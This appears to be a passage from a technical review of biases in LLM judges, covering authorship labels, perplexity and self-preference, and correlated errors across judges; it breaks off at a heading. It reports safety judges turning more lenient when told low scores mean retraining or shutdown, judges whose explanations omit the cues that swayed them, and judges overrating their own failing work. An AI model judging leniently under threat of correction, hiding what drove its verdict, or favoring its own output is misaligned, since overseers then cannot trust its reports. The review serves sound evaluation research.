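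*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) added notes to the judge's instructions. One note said that the first of two solutions followed an expert handbook and that the second took a "non-canonical approach". On code generation, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 78.1% when the first solution was correct and fell from 44.3% to 23.9% when the second was correct. The note therefore made the judge choose the first solution about 17 to 20 percentage points more often, whether or not it was correct.

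A note that the first solution came from the judge's own model family had almost no consistent effect on this judge. It also barely changed the accuracy of the study's GPT judge on code generation, which was 79.9% with the note and 80.0% without. Such a label may affect judgments of code less than judgments of stories because a program either works or doesn't. But the two studies also used different judges and wording, so this explanation is untested.

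### Telling a safety judge what its verdict will lead to

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, showed three judges 1,520 fixed answers: harmless ones, subtly harmful ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. The basic system prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." Three variants added a consequence:

- Models with consistently low scores would undergo retraining.
- Models with consistently low scores would be permanently shut down.
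- Models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

Across the two safety benchmarks, the largest effect was on subtly harmful answers from HarmBench. When the prompt mentioned deployment, DeepSeek R1 32B, a smaller model distilled from R1, called 23.3% of them unsafe, down from 33.1%. But on subtly harmful answers from WildGuard, the other benchmark, the same statement raised the share it called unsafe from 34.9% to 37.2%.

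The paper reports average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, where negative values mean fewer "unsafe" verdicts. The averages from its detailed results, shown below, are smaller.

| Judge | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | −2.6 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −2.4 |

All nine averages are negative, but they are not all independent, because each judge's three values share one baseline. An unusually strict baseline run would make all three variants look lenient, and the study did not repeat the baseline to rule this out.

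A stated consequence says nothing about whether an answer is harmful, but it can give a judge a reason to change its threshold. To minimize the expected cost of errors, a judge should call an answer unsafe when the probability of harm exceeds:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed harm)

If the two errors are equally bad, a judge should flag harm when its probability exceeds 0.5. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed harm, the threshold rises to 0.75. The threat of a shutdown could justify some leniency because it makes a false alarm worse. Deployment to millions of users makes a missed harm worse and should make a judge stricter, but the judges became more lenient on average.

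Gupta and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. A simpler possibility is that the judges reacted to something the three variants share, since each adds a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" to a one-line prompt. Testing a neutral paragraph of the same length would help separate these explanations.

### When an explanation never mentions the cue

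Gupta and colleagues also searched 4,560 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 32B for words such as "retrain", "consequence" and "production", and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning cannot reveal this bias.

The complete absence of matches is a reason to doubt the search. Many of the answers concerned dangerous subjects, including hazardous chemicals, and traces discussing them would sometimes use "consequence" or "production" for unrelated reasons. The detailed results also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts. The search may therefore have failed to read some or all of the traces. Running it on a few traces known to mention the cue would settle this.

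Marioriyad and colleagues provide better evidence that a cue can affect a verdict without appearing in the explanation. Claude 3 Haiku strongly preferred stories dated 2025 but never mentioned the date. A mention is not a dependable sign of influence either. Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, although swapping the labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

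The response format partly explains why the judges' reasons did not mention the added information. The judges had to give the verdict before a brief reason, so the written reason could not have produced the verdict.

The share of all explanations that mention a cue is also hard to interpret. If a cue changes 6 of 100 verdicts, a judge that reports it every time it matters will mention it only six times. A better measure counts mentions only on items where adding the cue changes the verdict, ideally items that get the same verdict in repeated runs without it. If the explanations for those items cite only clarity and accuracy, they are incomplete, but they don't show deliberate concealment, because the model may be unable to identify what changed its verdict.

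### The framework in *Faithful or Fabricated?*

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, offer a more systematic way to test verdicts and explanations together. Five small judges compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

| Condition | Labels in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| Truth | The stated source of each summary: an LLM or an older extraction program |
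| Flip | The same two labels, exchanged |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | The exchanged labels, followed by the original ones |

The main measure for verdicts compares their probabilities with those in the blind condition. It divides the shift toward the candidate the label favors by the total shift, including any into ties. If 10 percentage points move toward that candidate and 30 move into ties, the measure is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

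Two further measures apply to explanations, using only pairs whose verdict stays the same. The first is the distance in meaning between each explanation and the blind explanation. The second is the share of explanations closer in meaning to the favored label than to the opposite one.

In most tests, both summaries came from the same LLM, so their quality was nearly equal and the "Truth" labels were not literally true. The table shows how often the judges chose the first candidate when they had to give a direct verdict.

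| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

Tapwal and colleagues interpret these shifts as strong anchoring to the labels, but most of the shift came from adding labels at all. When the labels were exchanged, a judge that favored the "LLM" label would have switched to the second candidate, but these judges kept choosing the first. Half the difference between the last two columns estimates the effect of the labels' content, which is 10 points for Gemma, 5 for Llama and zero for the other three. When both candidates were the same text, the judges called a tie in at least 976 of 1,000 cases despite the different labels.

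The explanation results are also doubtful. The reported distances of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, would mean that two explanations of the same verdict were less alike than unrelated texts usually are. The highest share of explanations matching the favored label was about 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

The paper's proposed remedy is Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations as evidence, and may not change them afterward. It then scores each summary from the notes alone and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

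Labels barely changed the verdicts under this protocol, but the judge called 82% to 94% of pairs ties even without labels. Those ties were mostly reasonable, since two human annotators called 92 and 94 of 100 sampled pairs ties. Testing whether the judge can still identify the better work under this protocol would require pairs with a clear winner. The labels remain in the prompt while the judge writes its notes, so they can still influence which evidence it selects.

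### When a label is legitimate information

A label is legitimate evidence if it is true, helps predict quality even after the judge has read the text, and is relevant to what the evaluation measures. The date of a medical answer may meet all three conditions because treatments change, but the date of a short story is usually weak evidence of its quality.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) shows how to test whether following a label improves accuracy, although its models revised their own answers rather than judging others'. The models answered yes-or-no questions from medical, scientific and legal texts, then learned that another assistant disagreed. That assistant contradicted every first answer, so calling it an expert added no evidence. The expert label still raised the rate of reversals by 2.0 percentage points when the argument was identical, across four recent models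 including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8.

Reversals help only if they correct more answers than they spoil. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model reverses, and b the share of wrong answers that it reverses. Accuracy changes by:

(1 − a) × b − a × h

Accuracy rises only if b ÷ h is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, b is the share of its wrong answers that it reverses, and h is the share of its right answers that it reverses. At 90% initial accuracy, a model must reverse wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones to improve. In the main experiment, all five older models fell short of their thresholds and lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy after an expert disagreed. A team that wants its judge to use author labels could apply the same calculation to answers with known verdicts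 and true author labels.

Even an accurate authorship label may not belong in a judge's prompt. If a benchmark compares two AI systems and the prompt names them, the judge may score them by reputation, which the benchmark is supposed to test. A comment such as "correct code" is even weaker evidence, because the author of a broken program can add it just as easily. When an author's record does matter, such as in deciding which code changes need human review, a team can leave it out of the judge's prompt and weigh it separately, as with an earlier score.

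## Text the judge finds familiar

A team can delete an authorship label or an earlier score from the prompt, but a judge may also respond to the wording of the answer. If two summaries contain the same facts and one uses more predictable phrases, a judge with familiarity bias scores that one higher than its quality warrants.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a particular language model. For a text of N tokens, the perplexity is:

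exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token in position i after reading the tokens before it. The result equals one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. Suppose each word below is one token:

| Token | The | bridge | is | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The four probabilities multiply to 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. If the last word were "shut", with a probability of 1/64, the product would be 1/4,096 and the perplexity would double to 8, although the two sentences mean the same thing.

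A text's perplexity depends on the model and on what the model has already read. For example, a reply about bridge repairs is easier to predict after a question about the bridge. Some researchers instead report log-probability, either as an average per token or as a total. The total falls with every added token, so it makes long texts look less likely than short ones.

### Why a judge might reward predictable text

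Training lowers a model's perplexity on its training text, so low perplexity on a new text is a sign that it resembles what the model learned from. A judge uses the same network to predict text and to score it, so how well it predicts a text could influence the score it gives.

Stureborg and colleagues connect this idea with psychologist Robert Zajonc's 1968 work on the exposure effect, in which people come to like things simply because they have encountered them before. The analogy is loose because Zajonc's effect concerns repeated contact with the same thing, while a sentence can be predictable to a model even if that exact sentence never appeared in its training data.

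A judge that scores predictable text higher may be judging quality correctly, because garbled sentences and wrong words raise perplexity and also deserve low scores. To establish a bias, a study has to show that the judge favors predictable text more than people do, or that it favors such text even when quality is equal.

### GPT-4's scores for news summaries

Stureborg and colleagues grouped the SummEval summaries by score and calculated the average perplexity of each group. Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, and those it gave a 5 averaged 5.34. When the summaries were grouped by the human experts' scores, the average fell only from 6.80 to 6.36. The table shows the drop from score 2 to score 5 for all four criteria, along with the drop in the perplexity of the source articles.

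| Criterion | Summaries, GPT-4 | Summaries, experts | Articles, GPT-4 | Articles, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.81 | 0.44 | 1.81 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 1.55 | 0.99 | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| Fluency | 1.44 | 1.32 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Relevance | 2.02 | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Coherence is the most extreme case. The experts also gave more predictable summaries higher scores on every criterion, and their fluency scores fell almost as much as GPT-4's as the summaries became less predictable. Some of GPT-4's preference for predictable summaries is therefore probably a correct response to better writing.

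This comparison can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose two judges rank ten summaries in the same order, but one gives a 5 to the best two and the other gives a 5 to the best six. If better summaries tend to be more predictable, the stricter judge's 5s will have a lower average perplexity than the other judge's. GPT-4 was stricter than the experts, at least on consistency.

Stureborg and colleagues calculated the perplexities with a GPT-3 model because it was as close as possible to the judges. The perplexities therefore measure how predictable the summaries were to a related model, and GPT-4 might have found different summaries predictable.

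The results for the articles are harder to explain by quality, because the judge scored only the summaries. If unusual articles were harder to summarize well, the experts should also have given their summaries lower scores. But the average perplexity of the articles barely changed as the experts' coherence scores rose (7.67 to 7.63), while it fell from 8.32 to 6.51 as GPT-4's rose. The dataset has only 100 articles, with 16 summaries of each, so a few unusual articles could strongly affect these averages.

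### Perplexity as an explanation for self-preference

A model writes by selecting tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. A judge with familiarity bias would therefore favor its own answers even if it could not identify their author.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared replies from two models. They first measured self-preference in eight models. Their bias score is how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its own reply, minus how often it agrees when they prefer the other reply. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, giving it a score of 0.52, the highest of the eight.

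Errors in the human votes can inflate this score. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of the pairs. Suppose it was better in 92%, and people chose the wrong reply 5% of the time. Then 38% of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes. A judge that always picked the better reply would agree with people on 99.5% of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's reply but on only 62% of the others, for a bias score of 0.37. The same arithmetic gives a negative score to a weak model that usually loses, and three of the older open models did have negative scores.

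Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies, and compared how often the judge and people chose the first reply in each group. Four of the six open models in this test favored low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. Four of the six also chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies when the difference in perplexity was similar. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that familiarity is the essence of self-preference.

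GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, but this analysis excludes it because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. They added several Llama models, up to Llama 3.1, whose judgments also depended on perplexity more than people's did. Chatbot Arena has no human ratings of the added models' replies, so the comparison between a judge's own text and other text covers only the older models.

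### Self-preference at low perplexity

If familiarity fully explains self-preference, a judge should not favor its own text over equally predictable text by others. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric.

The measure covers only criteria that an answer fails. It divides the share that the judge wrongly passes in its own answers by the share that it wrongly passes in answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 20% in the unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 1.5.

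The researchers sorted the answers by their perplexity for each of nine open-weight judges. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer.

| Benchmark | Lowest quarter by perplexity (95% interval) | Own answers the judge recognized | Own answers it did not recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
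| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Among the most predictable quarter of answers, self-preference persisted on LiveCodeBench and, very slightly, on HealthBench. It was absent on IFEval, as expected if familiarity explains self-preference. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers to be useful. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the interval for the third quarter runs from 0 to 44.

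These results suggest that perplexity is not the complete explanation, but it could still play a large role. Answers in the same quarter can differ in perplexity, and a judge's own answers are probably the most predictable ones even within the lowest quarter, so some of the 1.48 could come from familiarity.

The results separate more clearly by whether the judge recognizes an answer as its own, especially on LiveCodeBench. Recognition is related to familiarity, though, because a judge may recognize its own answer precisely when the wording is predictable to it.

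GPT-5, the most biased judge, is again missing from the perplexity analysis. It wrongly passed 38% of the LiveCodeBench tests that its own programs failed, about 20 times the 1.9% rate for unrelated models' programs.

### A measurement of likelihood in newer work

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) recorded how probable each answer was to the judge that assessed it. The 9,312 judgments came from older open models that never assessed their own answers but tended to favor answers from their own model family. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for answers from other families.

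The researchers then fitted a statistical model of the verdicts with and without this information. Belonging to the same family raised the odds of a favorable verdict by about 35% when the model left the information out and by 12% when it was included. The coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. A general measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict the verdicts.

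Awuni and colleagues do not interpret the 61% as the share of the effect that familiarity causes. Predictable text may also have qualities the judge has good reason to value, and adding a variable to this kind of model can change a coefficient for purely mathematical reasons. Their likelihoods also cover only the first 400 characters of each answer.

### How much self-preference needs explaining

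A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell that its own solution is wrong. It would then sometimes vote for that solution because it is unsure, no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much apparent self-preference comes from such errors.

One study of self-preference took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. The study then replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. If the judge voted for the substitute just as often, its votes for itself were not evidence of self-preference.

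Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows four Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

| Judge | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over the baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
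| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge voted for its own worse answer most often, but it was close to guessing and also voted for other models' worse answers. The largest judge voted for its own worse answer least often but had the largest excess. The overall figure of 10.4% therefore does not show the real bias in some of the more capable judges, including Llama 3.3 70B, whose excess was 23.3 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

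This control tests uncertainty rather than perplexity. Another model's wrong answer can also be predictable to the judge, and any votes it gains for that reason become part of the baseline. The 10.4% therefore bounds only the preference specific to the judge's own text, not familiarity bias as a whole.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a newer study of medical answers, suggests that some self-preference is real. On one set of questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Differences in answer quality can't explain this gap, because both rankings are of the same answer. Familiarity could explain it, since an answer is likely to be more predictable to the judge that wrote it, but the result doesn't confirm this.

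*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that explicit labels crediting an answer to the judge or to another model bias verdicts, in addition to any effect of familiar wording.

### Answers in different languages

Comparing answers in different languages also tests the familiarity account, because models are trained on far more English than Yoruba or Swahili. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. One answer was in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They told the judges to ignore the language, but most still favored English when the question was in English.

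The researchers then examined whether perplexity explained the preference. For M-Prometheus 14B, a judge trained for multilingual evaluation, perplexity and preference correlated at about −0.3 to −0.4 in comparisons of English and Chinese. Squaring these values shows that perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences.

Zhou and colleagues also compared two regression models, one using only the difference in perplexity and one that added the languages of the answers. Adding the languages explained more of the variation, especially for Yoruba, though the gain was much smaller for Chinese. They conclude that a preference for low perplexity doesn't fully explain language bias.

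The conclusion is plausible, but the size of the extra effect is uncertain. As the researchers point out, their perplexity measurements contain errors, and an imprecise measure of perplexity leaves more of the variation in scores for the language variables to explain. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages. Models often split words in less common languages into more pieces, and the later pieces of a word can be easy to predict even when the model performs poorly in the language.

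A judge can also appear biased because it can't read the answer. When both answers were in the same language, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B did little better than guessing in Yoruba and Swahili. A team should therefore check that its judge can assess answers in a language before interpreting a preference for English as bias.

### Testing a judge for familiarity bias

The studies above mostly compare texts that already differ in predictability, so quality may differ too. A stronger test changes the predictability of a text and keeps its content the same, which is the experiment that Awuni and colleagues recommend for finding the cause. A team can run it in five steps:

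1. Calculate the perplexity of each answer under the judge itself, with the question as context. Count only the tokens of the answer.
2. Write a second version with the same facts, order and length, but with less predictable wording. Calculate its perplexity to confirm that it rose.
3. Have people check that the two versions have the same content and score both, without knowing the purpose of the rewrite.
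4. Have the judge score each version at least twice, in separate calls.
5. Subtract the difference between the human scores from the difference between the judge's scores.

The last step matters because unusual wording can make an answer harder to read. The following averages are invented:

| Scored by | Predictable version | Unusual version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
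| People | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

People also preferred the predictable wording, by 0.2 points. The estimate of familiarity bias is therefore 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4 points.

A third version, reworded but with the same perplexity, shows whether rewording alone affects the score. If the judge writes the predictable versions, the test cannot separate a preference for predictable text from a preference for the judge's own style.

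The team can test whether perplexity explains self-preference by applying the same rewrites to the judge's own answers and to other models' answers. If perplexity is the whole cause, making the judge's own answers less predictable should remove their advantage, and answers with equal perplexity and quality should get equal scores whoever wrote them.

#### Separating content from format

An answer can have high perplexity just because its opening or layout is unusual for the judge. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues ask the judge the question and record its own reply. A second model, GPT-4.1, then inserts the correct and incorrect answers into that reply, so that both have the same framing. They calculate perplexity only on the inserted words.

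This method works for testing whether the judge finds certain content familiar, but it would be a mistake in a test of style because it removes the differences the test is meant to measure.

#### Finding pairs of equal quality

If rewriting is impractical, a team can look for existing answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 0 to 10 on five criteria. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Three experts sorted a sample of 1,000 answers, chosen to be hard to separate, into groups of equal quality. The experts' groups agreed with the score-based method on 79.8% of the pairs.

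Matching answers by LLM scores costs little, but it can distort this test. If the scoring models also overrate predictable text, a predictable answer that they score as equal to an unusual one may actually be worse. A fair judge would then seem biased against predictable text. Using human scores for at least a sample of the answers avoids this problem.

#### When the judge's probabilities are unavailable

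Many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities they would assign to a text they are given. A team can instead calculate perplexity with a related open model, as some of the early studies did. That model will rank some texts differently from the judge, which usually weakens the measured link between perplexity and scores. A weak link is therefore less informative than it would be with the judge's own probabilities.

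### Correcting scores with likelihood

An early attempt to correct the bias used the judge's own mistakes as examples. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B on judging sentences written from structured data and on judging corrections of grammatical errors.

The researchers calculated two values for each text. The likelihood score is the log-probability of the text under the model. The unfairness score is the judge's score minus the human score, after both are rescaled to the same average and range. The bias score is the Spearman correlation between these two values across all texts. A positive bias score means that the judge tends to overrate likely texts and underrate unlikely ones.

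To choose examples for the correction, they rescaled both values to run from −1 to 1 and added them:

|likelihood + unfairness|

A likely text (0.8) that the judge overrated (0.7) gets a value of 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, while an equally likely text that it underrated (−0.7) gets 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The judge's prompt included the eight texts with the highest values as examples, along with their human scores. The comparison prompt included eight random examples.

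| Task and judge | Bias score: random, selected examples | Correlation with people: random, selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from data, GPT-3.5 | 0.38, 0.32 | 0.48, 0.58 |
| Sentences from data, Llama 2 13B | 0.17, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.46 |
| Grammar correction, GPT-3.5 | 0.43, 0.37 | 0.45, 0.52 |
| Grammar correction, Llama 2 13B | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.48, 0.52 |

All eight values improved, but only the increase from 0.48 to 0.58 was significant at the 5% level. Most of GPT-3.5's bias remained. The correlation with human scores is an important check because a judge's bias score can also fall if its scores become more random.

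The improvement may come from showing the judge texts on which it made large errors, whatever caused them, rather than from correcting likelihood bias in particular. A third prompt, with such texts chosen without regard to likelihood, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Text length can distort the bias score, because the paper defines the likelihood score as a total for the whole text, and longer texts tend to have lower totals. A judge that scores long texts lower than people do would therefore appear to have likelihood bias even if predictability had no effect on its scores. Averaging the likelihood score per token would reduce this problem.

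Ohi and colleagues expected the bias to matter less for criteria that depend only on the text, such as fluency, than for criteria that depend on the source data. GPT-3.5's results for sentences written from data partly fit this expectation, with a bias score of 0.26 for fluency and 0.43 for relevance. But its highest bias score, 0.46, was for grammar in the other task, and grammar also depends only on the text.

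The method needs human scores, and it is poorly suited to long documents because it makes every prompt longer. *ContrastScore* (2025) later used the bias score to measure likelihood bias in a different kind of automatic evaluation, but that does not show that the 2024 correction works on current judges.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest another approach, in which several models judge each answer and a model's vote counts for less when the answer has low perplexity for it. They did not test this. When discussing the cause of the bias, they acknowledge that high perplexity can also mean that a model knows little about the subject. Their weighting could therefore reduce the influence of the judge best able to assess a specialized medical answer.

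## Whether a finding holds for another judge model

A team that reads about an unstable judge usually runs a different judge model. The finding could carry over to that model in three ways: the effect could have the same direction, the same size, or verdicts could flip on the same items.

In the earlier-score experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a failing score from an earlier attempt lowered the average score given by each of the eight judges, by between 0.009 and 0.706 points. A team could reasonably expect a failing earlier score to lower its own judge's scores, but it could not predict by how much.

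The table shows which of these questions the main measure in each study can answer.

| Study | Direction | Size | Same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapetanovic and colleagues, earlier scores | Yes | Yes, for 20 answers | Only by type of task |
| Awuni and colleagues, model families | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues, wording | No | Yes | No, but the released verdicts can |
| Li, Dou and colleagues, rubric changes | No | Yes, with noise included | No |
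| Norman and colleagues, order of answers | No | Yes | No |

The last three measures do not show the direction of a change or preference. A flip rate counts changed scores whether they rose or fell. Norman and colleagues report how far a judge is from choosing the first answer half the time, but not which position it prefers. The wording effect in JudgeSense has an expected value of zero or less for any judge, so negative results for all 25 judges would not mean that a rewording made them all stricter.

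A team with verdicts from two judges can check whether rewording the prompt flips the same items for both. Suppose each judge changes its verdict on 50 of 250 items, or 20%. If the flips were unrelated, about 10 items, or 4%, would flip for both judges. If 30 items (12%) do, the correlation between the judges' flips is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5. The count should include only items on which each wording produced the same verdict twice, because random flips dilute the overlap. A high correlation would suggest that the items are borderline, and a low one that the flips depend more on the judge.

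### Judges from one vendor

JudgeSense tests 25 judges from eight vendors, and seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one vendor often share training data, training methods and default settings, so several of them can have the same sensitivity for the same reason. Counting each one as separate confirmation of a finding therefore overstates the evidence.

The size of the overstatement depends on how similar the models are. If every vendor supplies m judges, and the effects of judges from the same vendor have a correlation of r, the standard error of the average effect grows by a factor of:

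√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

With three judges from each of eight vendors and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √2, or about 1.4. The 24 judges then provide only as much information as 12 independent ones.

Bellibatlu and colleagues corrected for this by treating each vendor as a cluster, which made their standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. For the p-values in the table, they tested whether the average effect of rewording is larger than 0.02, their threshold for practical importance.

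| Task | Judges | Vendors | Standard error, independent judges | Standard error, clustered | p-value, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 6 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.0008 |
| Factuality | 24 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.0076 |
| Preference | 20 | 7 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.0416 |
| Relevance | 24 | 8 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.1055 |

All four tasks cleared the threshold when the analysis treated the judges as independent. With clustering, only coherence and factuality did. Preference missed narrowly. Its p-value is below the usual 0.05, but testing four tasks gives four chances of a false positive, and the correction the researchers used requires the third-smallest p-value to be below 0.025. (The paper describes these p-values as already corrected, but they match the uncorrected calculation, which is also the only reading that fits its verdict on preference.)

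### The withdrawn claim about tasks and judges

After analyzing 25 judges, the same researchers withdrew an earlier claim that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They had based the claim on only three judges, all from Anthropic. Those judges' effects on the same task differed by 0.014 to 0.122, while each judge's effects on different tasks differed by 0.124 to 0.162. That comparison mainly measured how alike three models from one vendor were. With 25 judges, the gaps on a single task grew to between 0.122 and 0.270.

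They now describe the two kinds of variation as comparable, which may be an overcorrection. The gap between the highest and lowest value tends to grow with the number of values, and each task has 19 to 24 judges while each judge has only four tasks, so comparing gaps tends to exaggerate the variation across judges. Standard deviations avoid this problem. Calculated from the published results, the standard deviation across judges is about 0.08 on coherence and 0.03 to 0.04 on the other three tasks, while across the four task averages it is about 0.07. The task may therefore matter more than the judge, mostly because coherence is so different from the rest. Withdrawing the earlier claim was still right, since three models from one vendor could not support it.

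### Errors that judges share

There is good evidence that judges from different vendors do not err independently, although clustering by vendor assumes that they do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven vendors, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine date from 2024 or 2025. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 people served as the correct answer.

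Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges, using the same formula as for shared flips above. The average was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

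People also disagree on many of these items, so some of the shared errors may come from judges reading an ambiguous sentence the same way. But ambiguity can't explain all of them. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers with a known winner, they were worth 1.99.

Sharing a vendor explained little of the correlation between judges. The two pairs of judges from the same vendor had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different vendors. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different vendors, and the highest was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two same-vendor pairs are too few to measure the vendor's influence well, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than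 350 models, found a similar pattern. Models with the same provider or architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

The clustered standard errors in JudgeSense may therefore still be too small, because strong judges from different vendors might also share sensitivities to wording. Neither study of errors tested this. Shared errors don't establish it, since two judges can misread the same sentence under every prompt wording and still change their verdicts on completely different items when the wording changes.

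### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge from one vendor may also favor answers from that vendor's other models. Awuni and colleagues tested this with four older open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. An answer received 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and a family's support is the average score of its answers.

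Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by comparing different judges' support for the same family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others would confuse bias with quality, because a judge from a strong family should often prefer that family's answers.

| Support | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| From the family's own judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
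| From the other three judges, on average | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| From the family's own judge to the other families, on average | 0.460 | 0.501 |

Comparing the first two rows gives the same bias for the Qwen and Yi judges, 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. The figure was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. By the obvious test, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased (0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160) and the Yi judge looks fair (0.497 − 0.501 = −0.004), because all the judges tended to rate Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

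The effect went in the same direction in all four families, and its size was fairly similar. A second run at higher numerical precision gave an average of 6.6 points, compared with 6.7 in the main run. But all four families are older models, so they are limited evidence of how current commercial judges behave.

Awuni and colleagues also found that the choice of judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. This figure probably overstates the effect of family preference, because even unbiased judges disagree on close comparisons. Swapping the order of the answers also reversed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

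### Whether larger judges are steadier

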